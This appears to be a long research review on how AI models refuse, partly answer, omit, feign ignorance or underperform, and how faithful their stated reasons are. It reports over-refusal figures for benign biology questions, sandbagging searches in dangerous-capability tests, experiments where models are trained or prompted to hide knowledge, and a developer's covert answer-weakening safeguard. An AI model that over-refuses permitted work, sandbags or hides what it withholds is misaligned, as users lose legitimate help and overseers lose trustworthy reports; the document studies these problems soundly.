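A cleaner test is to change something that cannot affect the danger and see whether refusals change. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 open-weight models how a particular kind of person would classify a text. It used 15 personas, such as "a Black person" or "an able-bodied person", and nine wordings of the prompt. The tasks would not help anyone do harm. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, or how polite or offensive a text was.

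The models refused 1.4 per cent of the logic prompts, 5.6 per cent of the politeness prompts and 14.7 per cent of the offensiveness prompts. The refusal rate also varied by persona, averaging 14.7 per cent for a Black person, 12.3 per cent for a white person and 4.2 per cent for an able-bodied person across models and tasks. The team balanced the texts across personas, so differences in how hazardous the texts were cannot explain the gap between personas.

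The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On offensiveness, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4 per cent of prompts, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 per cent. Newer models did not always refuse less, however, as Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models.

Some of these refusals probably had nothing to do with danger. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted any reply that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal. This would include replies in which a model objected that it could not judge a text without more context. The study is good evidence that irrelevant features affect whether models refuse, but weaker evidence that the models mistook the prompts for dangerous ones.

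For models released in 2025 and 2026, the most detailed figures come from biology. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 144 benign questions to 52 models, and most models answered more than 98 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3 and 78.7 per cent. Their mistaken refusals were concentrated in questions close to a dangerous subject, such as general questions about biosafety, rather than spread across biology.

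Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found a similar split with a different set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 returned provider refusals, which come from the company's service before any outside filter acts, on 33.1 per cent of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 32.0 per cent. Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini returned none. In biology at least, over-refusal now seems to be a problem with a few heavily safeguarded products.

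### Comparisons with official lists and expert judgement

Over-refusal tests can show that outward signs trigger refusals, but to find out whether a model notices a hazard, researchers need requests that someone qualified considers dangerous.

Weidener and colleagues used official lists to set the level of danger in their requests. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests, and within each set the task stayed the same while the target changed. The benign target was a human protein. The borderline target came from an organism that must be handled in high-containment laboratories or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The "dual-use" target was a toxin or came from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They gave each request to each of 19 models five times.

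Refusals rose with the official risk level overall, but models differed enormously in how well they separated the levels. The team measured this with Youden's J:

J = (refusal rate on dual-use requests) − (refusal rate on benign requests)

A model that refuses every request, or none, has a J of 0. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused about 95 per cent of all requests. Since a third of the requests were benign, it must have refused more than 80 per cent of those, so it can have done little to distinguish them from the rest.

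A high J does not show that a model assessed the hazard. The paper prints one dual-use request that names a toxin and adds in brackets that it is a "select agent", the official US term for a controlled pathogen or toxin. A model could get this request right from the label alone. The request asks for a protein that binds to the toxin, which is how a researcher might begin work on an antidote. The official lists classify the toxin, which is only weak evidence of what the answer would allow someone to do.

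Marshall and colleagues instead used fifteen experts with doctorates, who wrote 398 prompts that they thought a model should refuse for general users, alongside the 144 benign ones. The experts varied the tone and directness, and in some prompts they obscured the organism so that a model could not rely on its name. Each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review.

Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet also refused nearly a quarter of the benign prompts. Grok 4.20 refused 80.2 per cent of the dangerous prompts and less than 5 per cent of the benign ones. So some current products agree with the experts much more often than a crude word filter probably would.

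It is less clear which features the models use to tell dangerous prompts from benign ones. The benign prompts were generally shorter, more conceptual and less practical, so a system that refused detailed, practical questions about pathogens would score well. That rule has some basis in Bostrom's contrast between a blueprint and a general idea. But it is a proxy for danger, and it would fail on a detailed question with a harmless answer or a short question with a dangerous one.

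On one theme, which the team left unnamed for safety, most models also answered every prompt that the experts thought they should refuse. The simplest explanation is that developers had not covered the theme in training or in their filters. Developers may instead have judged it less dangerous than the experts did. If models worked out the danger of each answer for themselves, it would be surprising for so many to miss the same theme.

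These scores measure whole products, including their external safeguards. When the team repeated the test in July 2026, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12. None of Gemini's refusals came from a filter in the first run, but nearly all did in the second, so Google could have produced that change without changing what the model represents.

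### Hazards with no outward sign

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 46 "Red-Team" tasks that look like normal laboratory work but conceal a hazard, which becomes apparent only when someone analyses an attached file. They also included 61 "Routine" tasks, drawn from published research, that are harmless but can look dangerous because they often contain words such as "pathogen" or "toxin". Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks.

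The team ran 16 configurations, each a model paired with software that let it read files and use tools. Nearly every configuration refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks, the opposite of what a system that tracked hazards would do. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on Routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on Red-Team tasks, and the gap widened as the work required higher levels of laboratory containment.

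Configurations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that a single trigger, the surface text, causes both kinds of refusal. The reversed order is better evidence for that than the correlation, which is weak support on its own because strict systems would refuse more of both kinds whatever they were detecting.

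This evidence is mostly about the filters, though. In most configurations, the provider's filter produced most of the refusals, before the model had begun to reason. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40 per cent of the Routine tasks, while the model declined only 4 per cent. The low refusal rates on Red-Team tasks are also hard to interpret, because a model that does not work out what a protein does cannot respond to its danger. A failure to refuse may therefore reflect a weak grasp of biology more than indifference to risk.

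A second version of the test compared models with experts more directly. The team told the models that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to accept or refuse it and choose their reasons from a fixed list. A refusal of a Red-Team task counted as correct only if at least one reason matched a human reviewer's. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5 and 19.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 13 per cent when they were simply given the tasks.

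The improvement was small, and in one configuration GPT-5.5 itself now rejected 20 per cent of the Routine tasks. On these figures, asking the model to look for danger made it more likely to reject tasks in general and only slightly better at finding the real hazards. The team calls the estimates preliminary because the filters still blocked so many tasks that few were left for the models to decide.

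### Harmful text inside a harmless task

Material that the user supplies can also be plainly hazardous even when the instruction is innocuous. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compare this to a human translator who is asked to translate instructions for making a weapon, in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. Under professional codes, the translator should refuse, even though translation itself is harmless.

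The team used a model without safety training to write 2,500 texts and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged as harmful. They combined each text with nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or extending it, and gave every combination to each of nine models. They then ran each model's 12,213 responses through the same classifier.

On average, the models produced harmful output in 51.2 per cent of cases when translating, 40.0 per cent when summarising and 7.1 per cent when writing new posts on the same topic. Averaged over all nine tasks, the rate was 4.3 per cent for Llama 3, 35.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 38.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 21.7 per cent.

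These models evidently refuse less when the harmful material comes from the user, but this does not show that they miss information hazards. "Harmful" here means contrary to OpenAI's policy on hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Much of that material is objectionable but gives no one a new ability, and the user already had the text. Translating it can still add risk. Chu and colleagues point out that translating advice on bullying into French could harm people in French-speaking communities. But a model that translated a hateful text might have recognised it as hateful and treated translation as acceptable.

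In a smaller experiment, the team told six of the models to check whether 94 hateful texts were safe before translating them. The share of harmful translations was then below 5 per cent for five of the models, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it fell from 100 to 27.7 per cent. The models' verdicts and actions agreed in more than 93.5 per cent of cases.

Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harmful content but do not always use this ability, making them "unwitting accomplices". The results would fit equally well if the models recognised the content both times and took the request for a safety check as a sign that they should refuse. Researchers could test between these explanations by looking for a harmfulness signal in the activations when nobody has asked for a check, as Zhao and colleagues did for direct requests.

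### A danger that nobody has labelled

Almost all of these tests use dangers that people had already classified. A model that has only learned which topics to avoid should do badly on a new dangerous idea, but one that can work out an idea's consequences might still recognise the risk.

A poll by Opper, an AI vendor, informally illustrates how hard this is to test. The company asked 50 models what they would do if they were the first to think of a catastrophic AI-related risk. Forty-one said they would tell only a few AI researchers or companies, seven would wait for more data, two would tell nobody, and none would publish.

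The models nearly agreed, but the question had already described the idea as "infohazardous" and listed the drawbacks of each option, including panic if the idea became public. Many of the models' explanations repeat those drawbacks. The poll shows what models recommend once someone has told them that an idea is dangerous. A better test would describe the idea without the label, alongside equally novel ideas that carry no risk.

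### How to measure added risk

None of these benchmarks measures whether an answer makes harm more likely. Marshall and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on access to information, because they did not check whether the answers were accurate or usable. Mahato lists the real-world outcome as "not measured".

Studies of human performance come closer to measuring the hazard itself. Marshall and colleagues summarise a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures with or without help from mid-2025 models. The help had no statistically significant effect overall, though the novices who had it showed signs of progress on some steps. So many participants in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

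The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a comparison in which participants wrote a protocol for a known biological threat using either Reflection's model, Beam, or Kimi K3. An expert's scores averaged 0.4 for the Beam users and 6.6 for the Kimi K3 users. This shows which model was more useful for the task, but not how participants would have done without either. Reflection treats the result as one piece of evidence about risk, not as a standalone measure.

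Both studies evaluate access to a whole model, whereas a refusal concerns a single answer. For misuse, the added risk of one answer is roughly

added risk = (chance of success with the answer − chance without it) × chance that the asker intends harm × severity of the harm

Suppose answering an alarming question raises a malicious user's chance of success from 10 to 11 per cent, while answering a dull one raises it from 10 to 40 per cent. If intent and severity are the same, answering the dull question adds thirty times as much risk.

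An experiment could estimate the first term, the difference in success. Researchers would write questions that varied separately in how alarming they sounded, whether they broke a developer's rules and how much their answers were likely to help. They would give volunteers a harmless task of comparable difficulty and access to ordinary reference material. A random half would also receive the answer to one question. Experts would score the results without knowing which volunteers had received it. Other specialists would have to estimate intent and severity, which this kind of experiment cannot measure.

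The researchers would then put the same questions to models with the external safeguards switched off. If the models refused more often as the measured benefit rose, among questions that sounded equally alarming and had the same status under the rules, they would be tracking something close to the hazard. They would be tracking the hazard's outward signs if refusals changed with the wording while the benefit stayed the same.

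This experiment would be expensive because each question needs enough volunteers to detect a small difference. Success on a harmless substitute also may not carry over to the dangerous task. But even a few dozen questions would be useful, because existing benchmarks take their labels from regulators, specialists or company policy, and the experiment would show which of these best predicts how much an answer helps.

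## The ways in which an answer is withheld

Most safety benchmarks count refusals. But a model can also withhold dangerous information without refusing, and a count of phrases such as "I cannot" will miss this. The model can leave out part of an answer, with or without saying so. It can also claim not to know, or do the task worse than it is able to.

### One request answered in five ways

Suppose a user asks, "How do thieves steal cars with keyless entry, and what equipment do they use?" Suppose also that the model can answer in full, explaining that thieves relay the signal from a key inside the house to the car outside and naming the devices that do this.

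| Form | What the model might answer | What an observer must show, besides the model's ability to answer in full |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | It declines because the answer could help a thief | Nothing more |
| Declared partial answer | It explains the relay, recommends a signal-blocking pouch for the key, and adds that it will not name the equipment | That nothing else is missing |
| Silent omission | It gives the same explanation and advice, then stops | That the model normally includes this kind of detail |
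| Feigned ignorance | It replies that it does not know what equipment thieves use | That the model recalls the equipment reliably |
| Deliberately weak performance | It names devices that would not work | That it makes fewer such errors on harmless questions of equal difficulty |

"Deliberately" means that the subject or circumstances of the request, rather than the difficulty of the task, make the answer weaker. It does not imply a motive.

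Every row applies only if the model can give the full answer, so the observer first has to obtain the missing information under another condition. She might reword the question, ask from an account with wider access, or test a version of the model that the developer has not trained to refuse.

A single success is not enough to show that a model is withholding an answer, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. If the model names the equipment in 18 of 20 attempts from an approved account and in none of 20 from an ordinary one, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the counts are 3 and 0, the model may be unsure of the facts, and "I don't know" may be a fair answer. If no condition produces the information, the test cannot show whether the model lacks it or the observer has not found the right condition.

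Silent omission is particularly hard to establish because every answer leaves something out. An observer could ask a harmless question in the same form, such as how ornithologists record birdsong and what equipment they use. If the model routinely lists the microphones but never lists the devices when the question is about thieves, the subject of the question probably explains the difference.

### Training a model to answer in part

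OpenAI has moved its models from refusing towards partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They criticise refusal training for making the answer depend on the apparent intent of the request. In their main example, two prompts ask for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave all the details when the prompt read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

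In the first of the two stages of safe-completion training, a model receives a request together with OpenAI's safety rules for that subject, reasons about the rules and answers. OpenAI discards unsafe answers and trains the new model on the rest, with the rules removed from the request so that the model learns to recall and apply them without being shown them. The examples show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only high-level information, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives.

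The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the reward for each answer is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. To use invented scores, a full answer to the question about car thieves might get 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview with advice for car owners might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training would favour the overview. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, and the test is now whether an answer would make it materially easier to do harm. The model may give only a broad overview of commonly known car theft methods, and it should refuse even that if the user states a clear intention to do harm.

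Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. They compared o3 with GPT-5, and two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. In the smaller models, safe-completion training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on the others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about wrongdoing. The team scored helpfulness only for safe answers, and on malicious prompts it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

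The remaining unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. People who had not seen OpenAI's rules broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent.

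These are a company's results for its own product, but the controlled pair makes it fairly likely that the training method caused the gain in helpfulness. In the paper's printed example, GPT-5 states that it will not give the specifications, but none of the paper's main measures records whether a model mentions what it leaves out. The reward gives credit for transparent refusals, but the graders see only the request and the final answer, so an incomplete overview that seems complete could score just as well. The training may therefore have replaced some open refusals with partial answers that are acknowledged as partial, and others with answers that leave information out without saying so.

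*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives, although its own method keeps the refusal and is meant to make it more constructive. As more models replace bare refusals in this way, refusal rates will become a worse measure of how much models withhold.

### Whether an omission leaves a trace

A model that leaves something out may still reveal it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story of about 450 words. A second copy of the same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

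No story contained its secret word, but the readers picked the right word from a set of options 79 per cent of the time for stories by Meta's Llama 4, 78 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's story for "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. In a harder version of the test, the reader was given no options but could guess up to 20 times, and it named Opus's secret word in 14 of 30 trials.

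Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid any theme or image associated with the secret. Readers' accuracy on Opus's stories fell to 25 per cent, well below chance, so a reader who reversed every choice would have been right 75 per cent of the time. When its secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety. Accuracy was close to chance only for DeepSeek's model. Readers did name the exact word less often, in 2 of 210 trials compared with 45 before the instruction.

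How much a model leaks seems to depend on how much freedom it has. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, largely because the models told the same few jokes whatever the word was. Opus used one about atoms for 11 of the 15 words. Detection was also near chance for most models' five-paragraph essays. Telling a model to concentrate on a decoy word reduced leakage in most cases. With Llama 4, detection of the real secret fell to chance, while the decoy became detectable 71 per cent of the time.

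Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models they tested leak, but the evidence is strong for only five. Readers of Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories were right 45 per cent of the time, only slightly below chance, and could not tell the stories with a secret from those without one. Accuracy on GPT-5.4's stories was also below chance, at 42 per cent, but the other two models that read them did no better than chance, so any signal in the stories is of little use to a reader.

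The secret in these experiments was a word in the prompt, whereas a model that withholds a recipe for a poison has usually learned it in training. Telling a model not to mention a word also draws its attention to the word, which may cause the leak. The results therefore apply most directly to confidential material in a prompt, such as a company's instruction not to discuss its finances. They are weaker evidence that a model's answer to a chemistry question would reveal a step the model left out.

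### Detecting feigned ignorance

An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something may not know which subject to ask about. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, examined whether a model that conceals its knowledge of one subject shows signs of it when writing about others. They made three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters feign ignorance of athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. They avoided dangerous subjects because the models' existing safety training might have affected the results.

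The team made models conceal a subject either by training them further, which changes their parameters, or by only adding an instruction to the prompt. They then asked the concealing models and the unmodified originals for short stories unrelated to the hidden subject, and trained a small language model to tell which stories came from the concealing models.

A detector identified concealment with 98 per cent accuracy when training had produced it, but with only 63 per cent accuracy when a prompt had, where guessing would give 50. Ashok and colleagues attribute the difference to the further training, which made the models' prose less fluent and more repetitive. Prompting does not have this effect, so the detector may have learned to recognise bad writing more than concealment.

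The detector did worst in the conditions an auditor would face. When the team trained it on models and hidden subjects different from those in the test, it missed prompted concealment in most cases. Ten computer science students who first saw labelled examples were right 64 per cent of the time for prompted concealment and 70 per cent for trained concealment, but when judging individual stories for prompted concealment, they agreed with one another barely more often than chance.

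In the team's tests on versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, prompted concealment was also harder to detect in larger models, while concealment produced by training remained easy to detect at every size. On Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the detector did no better than guessing, even after it was trained on stories from the model being tested. Using a larger detector did not help.

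Holtzman and West found the opposite trend. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing detectable, while the 70-billion version leaked its secret word 84 per cent of the time. Their readers could also often tell which of two stories had been written with a secret, so knowing the candidate word does not explain the whole difference between the studies. These readers were mostly much more capable models and compared two stories side by side, whereas Ashok and colleagues' detector judged one story at a time and, with the largest models, gave every story the same label. That method failed, but a better one might find a trace. A single secret word may also affect a story more than an instruction to hide everything about philosophy. An auditor would rarely have a second story to compare, because it has to come from a version of the model that is not hiding anything.

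Ashok and colleagues conclude that developers should release their models' parameters so that auditors can run them without a hidden prompt. This would solve the problem when a prompt causes the concealment, but not when training does. The study shows how detectable feigned ignorance is when researchers create it, but does not measure how often commercial models produce it. False answers on censored political topics are better evidence of that, because the facts are public.

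### Underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities

Deliberately weak performance matters most when a developer is testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If the model selectively underperforms on such a test, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer might release it with too few safeguards. Developers try to keep ordinary refusals from lowering the score by testing a "helpful-only" version that they have trained not to refuse.

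Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a public report on their abilities and risks, describes a search for sandbagging. The company took 2,440 transcripts from its tests, including 1,700 from biological tests of the helpful-only version, 500 from cybersecurity tests and 240 from tests of AI research. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or unusually low helpfulness. Researchers then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

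In six of the nine cases, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to make a full effort. In another, the model considered a trick that would have inflated its score and rejected it as unfair. The remaining two came from a task asking for genetic sequences that would evade checks by companies that make DNA to order. The model's reasoning included an intention not to optimise the evasion too hard.

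Those two transcripts come closest to deliberately weak performance, but they do not clearly establish it. Anthropic notes that evading the checks conflicts with another requirement of the task, and that models make similar compromises purely to get the task done, so the answers were not obviously worse than usual. In one published excerpt, the model also warned that its answer would not work against modern checks, which makes it more like an openly partial answer than a hidden failure.

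Anthropic found no worrying cases in the final version of Mythos 5. It thinks the helpful-only version's hesitation probably had little effect on Anthropic's conclusions, partly because several of the most important biological tests used tasks that were not themselves dangerous.

The search was better suited to finding stated intentions than unexplained drops in quality. A transcript in which the model made a plausible mistake and never mentioned holding back would probably have received a low score. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5 before its release, found that the model could follow instructions restricting what it wrote in its chain of thought 64 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. This shows that the model can leave things out of its reasoning when told to, but not whether it does so unprompted. A chain of thought that shows no sign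 of withholding is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't hold back than it would be from a model without that ability.

A stronger test would compare scores on dangerous tasks with scores on harmless tasks that need the same skills. The two are hard to match, because few harmless tasks require exactly the knowledge that a dangerous one does.

### When the safeguard weakens the answer

A poor answer may also result from the developer's safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. It has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but has extra safeguards, so comparing the two shows what the safeguards do. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores on some tests to its safeguards, which pass certain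 requests to a less capable model.

For most restricted subjects, users could see when an answer was withheld. Separate classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In an explanation quoted by Constellation Research, Anthropic told users they would see a notice about the switch and a label naming the model that had answered.

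Requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, received different treatment. Anthropic has since replaced the relevant passage of the system card, but the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted it at length. Under the original passage, Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through safeguards that would "not be visible to the user". The possible methods were modifying the prompt, steering the model's activations, and adjusting its behaviour with a small amount of additional training. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

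A researcher might ask Fable 5 to plan a training system and receive a plan with an obvious flaw. She might think the model was bad at such work. If it then solved equally hard problems in other fields, or a colleague with access to Mythos 5 got a much better plan, she might conclude that Fable 5 had recognised her purpose and was evading the request. Her evidence would satisfy the test for deliberately weak performance, but that test shows only that the subject of the request lowered the quality of the answer. It cannot show whether the cause was the model's own assessment of the request or a mechanism that Anthropic had attached to the model.

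Asking Fable 5 whether it was holding back would not have settled the matter, because the model might have had no information about the safeguard unless it was a legible instruction in the prompt. Without that information, a denial would have been false but would not count as feigned ignorance, since the model could not have stated the truth under other conditions either. Early prototypes of the safeguard could have been especially misleading. Anthropic reports in the revised system card that they caused repeated reasoning failures, which would look to a user like a model struggling with the problem.

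Critics objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden limits on his access appalling. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while preventing others from doing the same.

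Anthropic probably hid the safeguard because a visible block shows a determined violator which requests to reword. But hiding it also meant that people whose requests it caught by mistake could not know they had anything to report. The hidden safeguard was also in tension with the company's constitution, which forbids Claude to pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best, because it could produce the same result without any choice by the model.

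Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release, and a spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, according to an announcement that Willison also quoted. This dealt with Ball's and Lambert's complaint about secrecy but left Howard's largely unanswered, because the restriction remained. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it altogether.

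Developers who build products on Fable 5 can choose to have blocked requests sent automatically to another model. Anthropic records the switch in the data it returns to the developer, but the developer's product may not display it. If it doesn't, the user sees only a weaker answer.

Anthropic disclosed the biology safeguards from the start, but they were extremely broad. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), the company explains that it intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it and reported about 85 per cent fewer biology-related handovers in its own testing. The announcement gives no figure for dangerous requests that the new classifier misses.

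Users asking about symptoms or laboratory results would have found Fable 5 much more forthcoming after the update, although Anthropic describes changes only to the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, describes additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity.

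## What rationalisation is and how it can be detected

A stated reason is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the answer, even if it is brusque or clumsy. A true and polite reason for refusing can still be a rationalisation if something else produced the refusal.

### Two kinds of rationalisation

An after-the-fact justification gives a reason that played no part in producing the answer. Suppose a model refuses a request because it contains the word "poison", then cites the danger to the public. The model would have refused even if there had been no danger.

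An enabling justification is a stated reason that changes the model's answer but has no support in the request. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car. The model reasons that the user is probably a locksmith and gives instructions it would otherwise have withheld. Self-jailbreaking, in which a reasoning model's own reasoning leads it to give a harmful answer, can work this way.

After-the-fact and enabling justifications need different evidence. Removing an enabling justification changes the answer, but removing an after-the-fact one does not. A test that measured only whether the reason affected the answer would therefore classify the locksmith assumption as faithful. To find the fault, someone also has to judge whether the request gives any grounds for the assumption.

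Several other things resemble rationalisation:

| Case | Did the stated reason affect the answer? | What else is true |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and faithful reason | Yes | The request supports the reason |
| After-the-fact justification | No | Something else produced the answer |
| Enabling justification | Yes | The request gives no grounds for the reason |
| Honest error | Yes | The reason is false, but the request gave some grounds for it |
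| Memorised formula | No | The same words accompany many different answers |
| Lie | Usually not | The speaker has the true reason available and states another in order to mislead |

A model makes an honest error if it mistakes a medicine's name for that of a similarly spelled toxin and refuses because toxins are dangerous. There is no sharp distinction between an honest error and an enabling justification, since people can disagree about how much a request supports the model's reason.

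A memorised explanation is easier to recognise. If a model writes "I can't help with that because it could cause harm" after refusing a weapon recipe, a song lyric and a tax question, the user can't learn from that sentence why the model refused any of them, although the stated reason will sometimes be right by coincidence.

To show that a model lied about its reasons, researchers would have to show that the reason it gave is false, that the model represents the real cause of its answer, and that it gave the false reason because of the effect this would have on the reader.

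### Sincere reports that are wrong

People also misreport their own reasons, often without meaning to deceive. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed many psychology experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices.

In one of these experiments, Bem and McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay tended to move towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had held the same opinion all along, although they had answered differently at the time. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. People who do not know that their opinion has changed are unlikely to be able to report what changed it.

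In another experiment, Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task and asked them to go through it again. Some heard that the research was very important, and others heard only that the experimenter was curious. The second time, the people given the weaker reason learned faster and had a smaller physical reaction to the shocks, as if they had decided the shocks were not so bad. But they did not report significantly less pain.

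Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons consult a theory about what would plausibly cause such a response, rather than a memory of what did. Their reports are therefore accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. This would explain why people answer fluently. Someone who has just recalled her mother's maiden name can only say that it came to her, but she can readily explain why she likes a colleague, because there are familiar theories about why people like each other.

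Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argued that the pair's own data could reflect cues about what the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A person may observe herself weighing two options without knowing what made her choose one.

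That objection is relevant to language models, whose written reasoning might accurately record the steps towards an answer but omit what biased them. Nisbett and Wilson's theory also suggests how a model could give good reasons without access to its own computation. It can learn from the human explanations in its training text that danger is a plausible reason for refusing to discuss poisons. It would then cite danger whether the danger or the word "poison" had caused the refusal. The human experiments show that fluent and sincere explanations can be wrong, but they cannot show that models produce explanations in this way.

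### The basic test

A researcher can test whether a stated reason produced an answer by changing what the reason refers to, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. She can then do the same with whatever she suspects is the real cause.

Suppose a model refuses most requests about poisoning people and says it refuses because the answers would be dangerous. A researcher suspects that it is reacting to the word "poison". She writes 100 requests of each kind below. The refusal rates are invented.

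| Example | Dangerous? | Contains "poison"? | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| How could I poison my neighbour? | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| How could I poison my neighbour's character in this board game? | No | Yes | 88% |
| What could I put in my neighbour's tea so that he never wakes up? | Yes | No | 20% |
| What could I put in my neighbour's tea if he dislikes milk? | No | No | 4% |

Removing the danger lowers the refusal rate from 90 to 88 per cent, while removing the word lowers it to 20 per cent. So the word accounts for most of the refusals in the first row, and the model's stated reason for them is largely an after-the-fact justification.

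In the last row, danger raises the refusal rate from 4 to 20 per cent among requests without the word, so the model does respond to danger. The effect nearly disappears when the word is present because the word alone is almost enough to cause a refusal. The explanation "this would be dangerous" could therefore be mostly false for the first kind of request and mostly true for the third.

Showing that a reason played no part takes much more data than showing that it played a large part. With 100 requests of each kind, a measured difference of 2 points is compatible with a true difference of about −7 to 11 points. The researcher would need around 2,000 requests of each kind to narrow this range to roughly 0 to 4 points.

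Keeping everything else the same is harder still. The board game request removes the danger but also introduces a game, and a model may have learned to treat games leniently. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing the danger in many different ways, so that the pairs don't all share the same side effect.

Changing the request shows whether the danger affected the answer, but not whether the model's sentence about the danger affected it. A model generates text from left to right, so a reason that follows "I can't help with that" cannot have caused those words, though it may still accurately report an earlier computation. A reason in the chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. To test whether it does, the researcher deletes or replaces the reason and lets the model continue. If the model gives instructions for opening the car when its reasoning mentions a locksmith,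 but declines after she deletes that sentence, the assumption enabled the answer. The deletion can fail if the model writes the assumption again, so she also has to check the new text.

### Experiments with hints

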